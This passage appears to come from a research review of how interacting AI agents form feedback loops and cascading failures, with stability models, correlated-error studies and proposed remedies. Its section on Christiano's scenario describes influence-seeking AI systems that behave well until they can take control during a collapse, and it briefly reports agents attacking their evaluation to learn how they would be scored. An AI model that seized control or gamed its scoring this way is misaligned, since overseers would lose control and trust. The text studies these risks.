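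In the discussions that did continue, Li found that the characteristics of the opening post weakened rather than amplified as agents replied to each other. Their half-life was 0.58 levels of replies when a person had probably started the discussion and 0.72 when an autonomous agent had. After one level, about 30% was left in the first case and 38% in the second.

Upvotes could also have amplified odd behaviour on Moltbook. An agent whose strange post is upvoted may write a stranger one. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most popular post, and that these later posts had less to do with the interests in their profiles. They based the first finding on the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. If the most popular posts tended to appear early, when Moltbook was getting the most attention, this share would be high even if votes had no effect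 on the agents.

The agents also drifted little from their profiles. Feng and colleagues scored how similar each agent's posts and comments were to its profile. Among agents that stayed active for at least a week, the average score fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the whole week. Posts and comments matched with random profiles typically scored 0.491. The agents' writing was therefore barely related to their profiles even on the first day, which left little similarity to lose.

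Trout and colleagues, citing Shapira and colleagues (2026), report that agents left to interact freely formed echo chambers that reinforced flawed reasoning, and that some kept talking and working together for at least nine days without human oversight. An echo chamber could amplify mistakes, because each agent's mistake would come back to it with another agent's support. But agents can also repeat the same mistake for nine days without making it worse. To find out which happened, researchers could compare the agents' reasoning on the first and last days, and give the same questions to agents that had worked alone for just as long.

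## Structural conditions that make these loops likely

On Moltbook, a deviation rarely came back to the agent that started it. In other arrangements, it may come back within seconds and be larger each time. This depends partly on how strongly the systems affect each other, how old their information is, how fast they act and how many links they have. It also depends on how similar they are and whether anything outside the group corrects them.

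### Strong coupling

Coupling is how strongly and directly one system's output affects another's input. Stronger coupling raises the loop gain, which is why the two house-price websites were unstable only when coupled. Researchers can rarely measure the gain between real systems, although the two Amazon sellers' published prices showed it.

AI systems can affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe agents that interact only through a shared environment, such as a market. In their hypothetical example, many buyer agents shop for energy or insurance on behalf of their users. One seller lowers its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it. The seller raises its price in response to the surge in demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

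The size of the response depends on how similar the agents' rules are. Suppose two energy retailers each charge $100 a month, and a retailer that gains all its rival's customers raises its price by $6, or proportionally less if it gains fewer. If every agent switches for any saving, a $1 price cut attracts all the rival's customers and leads to a $6 rise. If the agents instead require different savings, spread evenly between $0 and $20, the same cut attracts 5% of those customers and leads to a 30-cent rise.

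### Delayed observation

A system that acts on old readings can keep correcting a problem that no longer exists. Suppose two purchasing agents share a warehouse, and every hour each buys or sells enough rice to close 40% of the gap between the stock and its target. A faulty delivery leaves 10 tonnes too much. With up-to-date figures, the agents together remove 80% of the surplus every hour, so 2 tonnes are left after one hour and 0.4 after two.

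If the figures are two hours old, the two agents keep selling after the surplus has gone. The stock falls to 15.6 tonnes below the target, then rises to 21.5 tonnes above it, and the swings keep growing. A single agent with the same delay would overshoot by only 5.2 tonnes, then by 2.5, before the stock settled.

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) studied delay and coupling in a mobile network. They used working 5G software with a simulated radio link, and the network had 51 units of capacity to share out. Two agents with opposed aims managed it:

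- The service agent set capacity quotas for two groups of users. It raised the first group's quota by 2 units if data took more than 18 milliseconds to arrive, and the second group's if its speed fell below 8 megabits per second.
- The energy agent set a cap on the total. It lowered the cap by 2 units if less than 72% of the permitted capacity was in use, and raised it by 2 if more than 92% was.

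These rules can work against each other. A larger quota for the first group can leave more capacity unused, so the energy agent lowers the cap. The lower cap delays the group's data, so the service agent raises the quota again. Each agent acted every 5 seconds, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimate that a change took about 7 seconds to show up in the readings. An agent could therefore take another step in the same direction before the first one showed up, and overshoot.

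Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the two settings will enter a recurring cycle if the readings are this old and the loop gain is above 1. They assume this gain rather than measure it. They also only sketch the proof, and the sketch doesn't rule out that settings moving away from an unstable balance point could come to rest somewhere else, such as with the cap at its lowest permitted value.

In the experiment, traffic rose and fell twice during each six-minute run. The table shows averages over five runs for each arrangement. The cap's movement is the size of its swings, in units of capacity.

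| Arrangement | Cap's movement after the first 40 seconds | Cap's movement during the second rise and fall | Readings with the second group too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Service agent only | 0 | 0 | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 8.4 | 2.0 | 40.2% |
| Both agents with arbitration | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3% |

The cap moved when both agents were active, but the evidence for a lasting cycle is weak. During the second rise and fall in traffic, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 units in the five runs. A movement of 2 units is a single step by the energy agent. Only one run reached the swings of at least 4 units that the theory predicts with these settings. Large movements that mostly die out look more like a system settling into a new position than a lasting cycle.

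Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute the movement to the interaction between the agents, but they never ran the energy agent alone. It might have moved the cap just as much without a partner, because traffic was changing. The zeros in the service agent's row are expected, since that agent had no control over the cap. The interaction doesn't explain the slow speeds in the second group, which were more common when the service agent worked alone.

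The arbitration scheme, AURA, checks every change before it takes effect and accepts it only if three conditions hold: the quotas still fit under the cap, nobody has changed that setting in the last 8 seconds, and the change is at least 1 unit. The 8-second wait is slightly longer than the estimated delay, so an agent must see the result of one change before it makes the next. If requests conflict, those that restore a promised level of service have priority.

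AURA almost stopped the cap from moving and protected the second group's speed, but it did not help the first group. That group's data arrived late in 92.9% of readings, compared with 82.8% without any agents. The simulated radio link was too erratic to meet the 18-millisecond target reliably in any arrangement.

The waiting time contributed little to this result. AURA mostly worked by rejecting the agents' incompatible demands. Of the 548 requests it rejected over the five runs, 537 would have pushed the quotas over the cap, and only 11 came too soon after the setting had last changed. The waiting time was also the same throughout, so the experiment can't show how much it mattered. Both agents, like the Amazon sellers' programs, followed fixed rules and so had no training range to leave.

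### Speed beyond human reaction

When systems act faster, more round trips fit into the time before someone can intervene, though the gain per trip stays the same. With a gain of 1.1, a deviation doubles in about seven trips. That gives staff a week to notice if each trip takes a day, but if each takes a second, the deviation grows about 300-fold in a minute.

The flash crash took only minutes. Reid and colleagues argue that AI agents could bring loops this fast and large to markets outside high-frequency trading, but they have no measurements of this. Such loops would still need a gain above 1 to grow.

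A slow loop can also escape control if nobody is watching it. The Amazon prices changed only about once a day and still reached $23 million. A person's instruction may fail to reach an agent even when there is plenty of time to deliver it. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that takes several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one.

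Slowing a loop down can leave its agents acting on older information. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, which would give people time to react. But if the purchasing agents in the warehouse kept ordering while earlier orders were delayed, they would overshoot even more. Requiring them to wait for the result of each order before placing another would avoid this.

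### Dense connection

In the 1970s, the ecologist Robert May proposed a mathematical model of how the number of connections affects stability. At the time, many ecologists believed complexity helped keep ecosystems stable. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), May intended his "toy model" partly as a provocation. Allesina and Tang (2011) extend the model in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* and point out that the mathematics applies to any system of differential equations at a balance point, not just to ecosystems.

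The model has *n* members. Each would return to normal by itself after a small disturbance, at a rate set to 1 (the self-damping). Any member affects any other with probability *C*. The strength of each effect is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so an effect is equally likely to be positive or negative. For large *n*, the network is almost certainly stable if

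σ√(*nC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if this number is above 1.

Roughly, the square root appears because random influences partly cancel. Each member receives about *nC* influences, some pushing it up and others down, so their typical total grows with the square root of their number. If that total is too large for the self-damping to offset, deviations grow.

If σ is 0.25 and *C* is 0.1, the formula gives 0.79 for 100 systems, and the network is stable. For 200 systems it gives 1.12, and the network is unstable, although no individual system or link is worse. The limit is 160 systems. An operator could make the larger network stable again by splitting it into two unconnected groups of 100.

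The limit changes if the two directions of a link are related. Allesina and Tang consider pairs with opposite effects, like a predator and its prey. More prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the prey, so each deviation causes a change that opposes it. The limit for σ√(*nC*) rises from 1 to 2.75, which allows about 1,200 systems in the example. They also consider pairs whose effects are both positive or both negative. A deviation then comes back in its original direction, and the limit drops to 0.61, or about 60 systems. If every effect in the network is positive, a different formula applies, and the example becomes unstable at just over 50 systems.

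Two agents with opposed aims can form a destabilising pair, because their effects on each other can have the same sign. In the theory behind the mobile-network experiment, a lower cap leads to a higher quota, which creates pressure to lower the cap again. Both effects are negative, so together they reinforce the original cut.

More links can also make a network safer, as the sociologist Duncan Watts shows with a model in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). He set out to explain why small shocks occasionally cause very large cascades. In the model, each member of the network switches state when the fraction of its neighbours that have switched reaches its threshold.

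Suppose every agent has a threshold of 20%, meaning that it adopts some odd behaviour once at least 20% of its neighbours have. One neighbour is then enough to convert an agent with four neighbours (25%) but not an agent with ten (10%). *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains that Watts called a member with *k* neighbours vulnerable if its threshold is above zero and at most 1/*k*, so that a single neighbour can convert it. A small shock can spread widely if there are enough links to connect the vulnerable members but not so many that most members stop being vulnerable.

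An extra link adds another influence in May's model, but in Watts's it also makes the other links count for less. A pricing program that reacts separately to every competitor is closer to May's model, while an agent that adopts a behaviour once a certain share of its group has done so is closer to Watts's. The copied errors that Xie and colleagues studied fit May's model.

Designed networks may not behave like either model, partly because their links aren't random. Many agents may depend on one manager, exchange or popular tool. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) lists a version of May's condition with an extra factor for networks whose members have unequal numbers of links. A non-random structure isn't necessarily safer, since Allesina and Tang found that realistic food webs were less stable than predator-prey networks with randomly arranged links. However, they kept the average link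 strength the same, whereas an engineer could weaken the links in a system that has many.

Both models also leave out features of real systems. May's condition doesn't include delays, and it covers only small deviations from a balance point, so it can't reveal a tipping point further away. In Watts's model, a member that has switched never switches back, whereas a trading program that has paused can resume. Learning agents can also change how strongly they react, so a network that starts below May's limit could later exceed it.

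### Similarity among the systems

Similar systems tend to react to the same signal in the same way at the same time, so their effects add up, as with the fourteen hedge funds. Using models from different companies in a market may not prevent this, because these models often make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

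Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Switching to a better model could therefore make a group of systems more alike. However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would produce agreement between models with little in common. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake, which would affect accurate models most.

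Agreement of this kind can affect many decisions at once. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Part of the difference is reasonable, because an unsuitable applicant should rank low everywhere.

Comparing models two at a time can understate the risk that they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on 3.3% of the first set (16 questions) and 3.0% of the harder second set (6 questions). A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted only 0.1% and 0.5%. The gap remained with only one model from each company. Because the counts are so small, a few faulty questions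 could account for much of the gap.

Software shows the same problem. In N-version programming, developers write several versions of a program independently, hoping they won't fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had different AI coding agents write versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Eighty-one pairs of programs in different languages had identical patterns of failure. Many other pairs by different agents failed in clearly different ways, so variety helped but did not make the failures independent.

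Correlated forecasting errors can be weak evidence that models are similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like one. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors can correlate even when the forecasts don't. If two forecasters guessed independently around 50% on a series of coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. Stronger evidence of similarity is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

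Counting suppliers is therefore a poor way to measure variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues this, and recommends comparing how the models behave and checking whether the comparison predicts joint failures.

All these studies tested models or programs separately, so they show correlated failures, not loops. Shared habits strengthen a loop only if the systems also affect each other, as the buyer agents do when they all move to the same seller.

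Differences between systems also carry a risk, because an unlike partner may be less familiar, as in Stastny and colleagues' bargaining games. Reid and colleagues add that agents from two organisations may interpret the same word differently, for example when a field is labelled "deadline". However, in Ko and Geiping's debates between different models, most models moved little further into new territory than a change of topic would have taken them.

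*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes both risks, though it explores scenarios and does not measure them. In its imagined electricity network, trading agents could herd, and agents of different kinds could cause market chaos. Two companies could have both problems at once if their agents run on the same model but have different instructions and tools. The agents may share the model's blind spots and still send each other unfamiliar messages.

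Variety can also help a cascade spread. Suppose every agent in Watts's model has ten neighbours and a threshold of 30%. One odd agent converts nobody. If instead half the agents have a threshold of 10% and half have 50%, the average is still 30%, but one odd agent converts its sensitive neighbours. They convert their own sensitive neighbours, until many of the less sensitive agents have five converted neighbours and switch too. Variety helped in the energy market because the identical agents there were all extremely sensitive.

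### No fixed outside reference

Systems that mainly check their work against each other's can drift together without detecting it. Suppose two stock-keeping agents take turns updating a figure, each starting from the other's latest version and adding a random error of typically 1 unit. After 100 updates, the figure is typically 10 units off. If each update instead gives 10% weight to an accurate physical count, the typical error never exceeds about 2.3 units. The count limits the error because it does not depend on what the agents write.

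The best evidence that such a reference helps is Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that keeping the original human text in the training data limits model collapse. Researchers are less certain how much a human or a real measurement would steady systems that are already in use. Conversations between chatbots often drift, which suggests that the lack of a human matters, but most of those experiments didn't include comparable conversations with people.

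Another AI system may be a poor substitute for real data. Kim and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers and found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. This can happen even if the two models have never exchanged a message.

AI systems could lose human forecasts as a reference if people begin to copy the systems' forecasts. The human forecasts in Spiro's data were far more accurate than any of the three models'. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to see whether people's forecasts had moved towards the models'. They had, but people's forecasts had also moved towards the correct answers, which was enough to explain the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the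 one Spiro estimated, so it would probably have missed a small influence.

Agents also increasingly rely on material that other agents produced. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that agents can connect to through a common standard. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An AI-written tool can still be accurate, and one that reads a real thermometer provides an outside reference. But an agent that looks up a seller's reputation may find only what other agents have reported.

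The next table summarises how each condition affects loops and how good the evidence is.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coupling | Raises the loop gain | Proofs, and the two sellers' prices on Amazon | Strong in theory, with few real measurements |
| Delayed observation | Causes overshooting and can destabilise a stable group | Calculations, and a mobile-network experiment that did not vary the delay | Strong in theory, weak for AI agents |
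| Speed beyond human reaction | Leaves less time to intervene but does not raise the gain per trip | The flash crash, and arguments about future markets | Moderate |
| Dense connection | Destabilises if influences add up, but can protect if they dilute each other | Models of random networks, and experiments on copied errors | Moderate, and the direction depends on how the agents react |
| Similarity | Makes reactions coincide, but also makes partners more familiar | Measurements of shared errors, and small bargaining games | Strong for shared errors, weak for loops |
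| No fixed outside reference | Lets errors accumulate | Calculations, and experiments on training data | Moderate for training, weak for systems in use |

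## The argument that automation failures could cascade across an economy

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes failures that spread beyond a single market or conversation to a whole society. In this scenario, companies, police forces, governments and armies have come to depend on AI systems. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack creates conditions that a few of these systems can't handle. Their failures make the disturbance larger, which takes more systems outside the range of their training, and some of those fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes, and society never recovers.

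Christiano wrote this to show what might happen if developers can't build AI systems that try to do what people want, but in the comments he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### Five premises

The scenario depends on five premises:

1. People rely on automated systems for essential services and can't quickly go back to doing the work themselves.
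2. The coupling between sectors is strong enough for a failure in one, such as electricity, to disrupt others, such as transport.
3. Failures enlarge the shock, so that more systems meet unfamiliar conditions.
4. Many systems have the same weaknesses, so one unusual situation can disable a lot of them.
5. People respond too slowly, or the shock disrupts their response.

How far a cascade spreads depends heavily on the third premise. If each failure causes 0.8 further failures on average, one failure leads to five in total. If each causes 0.95, the total is 20, and above 1 the cascade can continue until few systems are left to fail. Shared weaknesses can make even a fading cascade disastrous, because one shock can disable many systems at once. At the rate of 0.8, a shock that disables 1,000 systems would lead to 5,000 failures in total.

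Christiano gives no figures for any of this. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, later reread the post and found its description of the cascade too vague. He couldn't tell from it what the systems would do or which shocks people could recover from, and he came to consider the scenario less likely.

### Brittle systems and systems that seek influence

Much of Christiano's argument concerns AI systems that try to gain influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system that sought influence could perform well because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Christiano considers it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default. They would behave well while people could still recover from a large failure and shut them down. Once people could no longer do so, the systems might gain more by taking control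 during a collapse.

Failures could also cascade among AI systems that don't seek influence, if those systems are brittle, meaning that they work well in familiar conditions and badly in others. People could then switch off the broken systems and rebuild, even if slowly. In Christiano's version they probably couldn't, because powerful influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards. Evidence of brittleness therefore supports the prediction of a severe disruption much more than the prediction of a permanent loss of control.

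Ngo also doubted that influence-seeking systems would welcome a collapse, because the most influential ones would have the most to lose and so would have reason to police each other. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment, which is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, replied that the systems might act because they expected people to take back their influence later. He added that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the same period without strong coordination. Ngo thought that coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

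METR investigated a joint attack by OpenAI agents. The attack is only weak evidence that rival companies' systems would cooperate to take control, because the agents all came from one developer and attacked mainly to find out how their tasks would be scored.

The owners of brittle systems have a reason to prevent a collapse, but each would bear only part of the damage. Trout and colleagues point out that everyone benefits from research on failures that spread between companies, so no single company has enough incentive to pay for it.

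### Shared suppliers

There is good evidence that a fault at one company can disrupt many others. In seminar slides, Woods (2025) describes how a single breakdown can cut off critical services to many apparently unrelated organisations, using as the main example the 20 October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Such outages support the second premise, but they would support the third only if the affected services had then made the outage worse.

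AI agents also depend on a few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that agents run on. This concentration matters to insurers because it can cause losses for many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $20 million. If they all come from the same faulty model, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

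Trout and colleagues distinguish three ways losses can accumulate. A supplier that everyone depends on may fail. An outside event, such as a court ruling that makes AI developers liable for more kinds of harm, may affect many companies at once. Or agents may interact in ways that change each other's behaviour. Only the third involves a feedback loop between AI systems, and it has the least evidence. Trout and colleagues compare it to bank runs and flash crashes, but report that no such episode among AI agents has lasted long or caused catastrophic losses.

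Insurers currently exclude some of these losses, such as those from large outages at model providers, and limit cover to tens of millions of dollars. This shows that they take the risk seriously, but they might treat a small risk the same way if they couldn't estimate it. The lead author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI and would benefit from a larger market.

Insurers could make a shock worse by withdrawing cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion in lost economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew again. In that case, people's decisions would cause much of the additional loss.

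### An imagined electricity market

Darius and colleagues, of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describe how AI systems might amplify a shock. In their scenario, trading programs in an electricity market buy in response to a favourable forecast for renewable energy. The price rises slightly, so programs that follow trends buy too. News services report the rise, which prompts more buying, until prices have little to do with the cost of generating power. An outage at a large power station or a wave of selling can then cause a crash.

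The first step is doubtful because a forecast of plenty of wind or sun normally lowers electricity prices. A shortage warning would be a more plausible trigger. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that mature trading agents might not follow prices indefinitely, but argue that even brief imitation could do serious damage.

Other programs in the scenario trade against the trend, which dampens it. Suppose trend followers turn every 1% rise into a further rise of 1.2%, and these other programs take back 0.4 percentage points. The loop gain is 0.8, so the rise fades. If three quarters of the other programs pause because prices look strange, as many share-trading systems did in 2010, the gain becomes 1.1 and the rise grows.

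Darius and colleagues cite evidence from Chang and colleagues, who found that participants in energy markets followed each other more during extreme oil-price swings and crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They also cite a simulation by Paudel and Das in which competing programs that set electric-car charging prices learned, to a moderate degree, to keep prices high together. These findings support the claim that amplification occurs within a market. Darius and colleagues assume the next step, in which wild prices threaten the electricity supply and then everything that depends on it.

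### Backups and human operators

Most companies that build applications on AI models keep a second provider ready, according to Trout and colleagues, so one provider's failure would not disable all of them. But switching moves demand to the remaining providers, which can overload them. Suppose three providers of equal size each use 60% of their capacity. If one fails, the other two must each run at 90%, which they can manage. If all three were at 70%, the other two would each need 105% of their capacity and would be overloaded.

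*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, illustrates this problem with a fictional scenario set in July 2028. A minor bug hits a large internet company. Its customers' AI agents automatically rent servers elsewhere, but the agents at other cloud companies treat the rush as a possible cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch on their own servers, which strains the electricity supply, so the power companies' agents impose rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars lose their connection, pull over and block ambulances. Meanwhile, small investors' trading agents try to profit from the turmoil and throw the stock market into chaos.

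The essay compares this to a flash crash that affects "all networked systems in the world". It presents the story as fiction, and the story assumes that each failure leads to the next. Real events support only some of these links. The outages of October and November 2025 disrupted many internet services, and San Francisco's power cut stopped robotaxis in the streets. The story still shows how a cascade could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

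People can interrupt a chain like this, as the authorities eventually do in the story by closing the markets, but they need accurate information. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten all-out retaliation. The retaliation is automatic in one version, while in the other people decide, but with instructions to retaliate if the system reports an attack. A single malfunction leads to war in both versions. To have a good chance of catching the error, the operators in the second version would need another source of information, such as a direct line to the other country.

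### A disaster without a breakdown

Critch also describes a slower disaster that requires no shock. He is interested in processes that continue whichever agents carry out each step, even if some drop out for a while. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

His main example is competition between companies. Companies that let software make their decisions work faster than those that don't, and push them out. Eventually, the automated companies trade mostly with each other, and regulators can't follow what they are doing. The companies provide people with cheap goods for a time, but finally use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. He describes one version in which companies automate management before engineering and another in which they do the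 reverse, and both end the same way.

This story depends on the first and last of the five premises, reliance on automation and an inadequate human response. It does not require an initial failure that other systems amplify, so making each system more robust to unfamiliar inputs would not prevent it. Critch offers the story as an illustration, without measurements.

Companies' software could use up the drinking water their human owners need, even if it really served those owners. An owner who slows down alone may lose business to a competitor, so owners could all dislike the outcome and still contribute to it. They would need an agreement to stop, and whether they could reach one in time is a separate question from how well any company's software works.

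### Repairs after small failures

Small failures may prompt repairs long before a large one happens. Donald Hobson argued in the discussion of Christiano's post that automated systems would probably cause several public outcries early on. People would learn how the systems fail, and mistrust would slow their introduction. Trout and colleagues add that developers rebuild large parts of AI software every few months, so flaws have less time to accumulate unnoticed. Security researchers also found most of the known vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them on a large scale.

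This experience may not help with rare combinations of failures. Suppose a hospital depends on a scheduling agent, a cloud service and a power supply, and each fails on one day in 100. Staff get three or four chances a year to learn to cope with each failure. If the failures are independent, all three happen on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if a regional disaster also disables all three every ten years, they fail together about 270 times as often as that estimate. Staff who handle each failure well may never have practised for all three at once, and their usual way of coping with one may depend on the other two systems working.

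The same problem affects layers of protection. Dung and Mai point out that combining safety methods works only to the extent that they don't fail together. During an outage, five safeguards that all depend on the same cloud service could offer little more protection than one.

Christiano suggests that handling small failures well could leave people less prepared for a large one, because they may get no medium-sized failures to warn them. Critch adds that engineers who fix a problem in a tightly coupled system often have to add more coupling. An automatic switch to a second cloud company, for example, solves one company's outage problem but connects two previously unconnected companies.

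### Whether better models would fail less

More capable models may cope better with unfamiliar conditions. In the editing tests by Laban and colleagues, newer models preserved far more of the documents than older ones. If better models cut the number of further failures each failure causes from 1.6 to 0.8, cascades that would have kept growing would die out.

But companies also give more capable models more work and less supervision. If each system affected twice as many others, the number would return to 1.6. Trout and colleagues report that reliability, which includes consistent behaviour and robustness to changed conditions, has improved more slowly than capability. The remaining failures may also coincide more often, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers as each other.

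## Ways to keep interacting systems within familiar conditions

Companies whose agents deal with each other can interrupt a feedback loop at several points. They can train agents with a wider range of partners so that fewer situations are unfamiliar, or have an agent stop when it meets an unfamiliar one. They can also slow or weaken the connection between agents, and keep comparing the agents' work with something outside the loop. Each remedy makes the agents slower or less useful, or takes effort to agree on.

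### Training and testing with varied partners

An agent can perform very well with the partners it trained with but poorly with new ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios to test for this. Researchers train agents together in a simulated setting, then test them in the same setting with agents they have not encountered before. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the setting is kept familiar so that the test measures how agents cope with an unfamiliar social situation.

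One setting is based on the stag hunt, a game in which two players earn most if both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer for a player who can't rely on the other. The researchers used the same algorithm to train one group of agents to maximise the group's reward and another to maximise each agent's own reward. With their usual partners, the first group scored 41.6 and the second 29.5. With unfamiliar agents that mostly hunted hare, the first group scored 2.4, barely above the 1.3 that random actions earned, while the second scored 26.4. A developer who chose the agents with the higher training score would therefore have chosen the ones that did much worse with unfamiliar partners.

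The Concordia Contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), applied the same idea to language models. Twenty-five teams built agents around one small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the organisers tested the agents on hidden versions of five text-based settings, including haggling between merchants and organising a strike. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios they had used during development. But the hidden scenarios also changed the time, the place and the number of players, so unfamiliar partners may explain only part of the drop.

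Training with more kinds of partner helps a system work with unfamiliar ones. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PopGen* using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. Each learning cook trained with eight scripted partners, which had between one and eight different behaviours among them. With one or two behaviours, every learner failed completely with at least one unfamiliar partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. Cooks that had trained with self-play partners never put an onion in the pot for a new partner, because their training partners had mostly done that job.

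Training with varied partners did not reliably produce a successful cook, though. In the main comparison, the average score with the worst partner was 31.2, with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five training runs. One or two runs must account for most of that average, so a developer who trained a single cook this way could easily get one that still fails. The test partners also followed fixed scripts, whereas the attackers that beat KataGo searched for its weaknesses. Developers have to build and maintain the pool of partners too, and another company's next model may not behave like any of them.

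Language models may depend less on familiar partners than older agents do. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between the teams made up of only one of those models, whereas older agents often did much worse with a new partner. This evidence is preliminary and covers only two models. Collaboration can also fail for reasons other than an unfamiliar partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that many that did well alone did much worse when working with another agent. A useful test would therefore pair an agent with a copy of itself as well as with unfamiliar agents.

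### Stopping or asking for help

A detector for out-of-distribution inputs scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score might be the model's lack of confidence, the input's distance from the training data, or the disagreement between several trained copies of the model.

When staff check messages that a detector flags as unfamiliar, false alarms can add a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the ordinary ones. Staff would have to check 2,088 messages to find those 90. Raising the threshold for flagging a message would reduce their work, but the detector would then miss more of the unfamiliar ones.

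In the CoinRun experiments that Plaut describes, the agent could hand control to a supervisor for the rest of the level. One of the two best rules was to ask for help when the agent gave no action a high probability. The other was to decide at random at each step whether to ask, so an agent that spent a long time on a level would probably ask. The second rule works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. An agent that makes payments could do a lot of damage before it happened to ask. The first rule would probably have missed the ring attacks in Go, since KataGo stayed confident until just before it lost.

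Language models often fail to notice that they don't know how a partner will interpret them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small cooperative games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Since they haven't agreed what the light means, a guess based on it is right half the time and earns nothing on average, while letting Bob see the animal guarantees a net 5 points.

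Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that no signal was more natural than another, then chose one in which "on" meant cat, but GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually paid. Newer models were not consistently better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pay more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2.

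Agents did better when they shared a written rule to avoid any signal that could just as well mean the opposite. With this rule, models consistently paid to show Bob the animal, and failures became less common in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the rule also made agents too cautious, so they kept choosing the safe option in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played. It helped much less when models wrote programs to play for them, and it only works between companies if their developers agree to use it.

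A single agent can quit risky tasks without becoming much less helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) told language-model agents to quit simulated tasks that seemed too risky. Across twelve models, the average safety score rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. These scores don't measure how quitting affects other agents that are waiting for an answer.

### When many systems fall back at once

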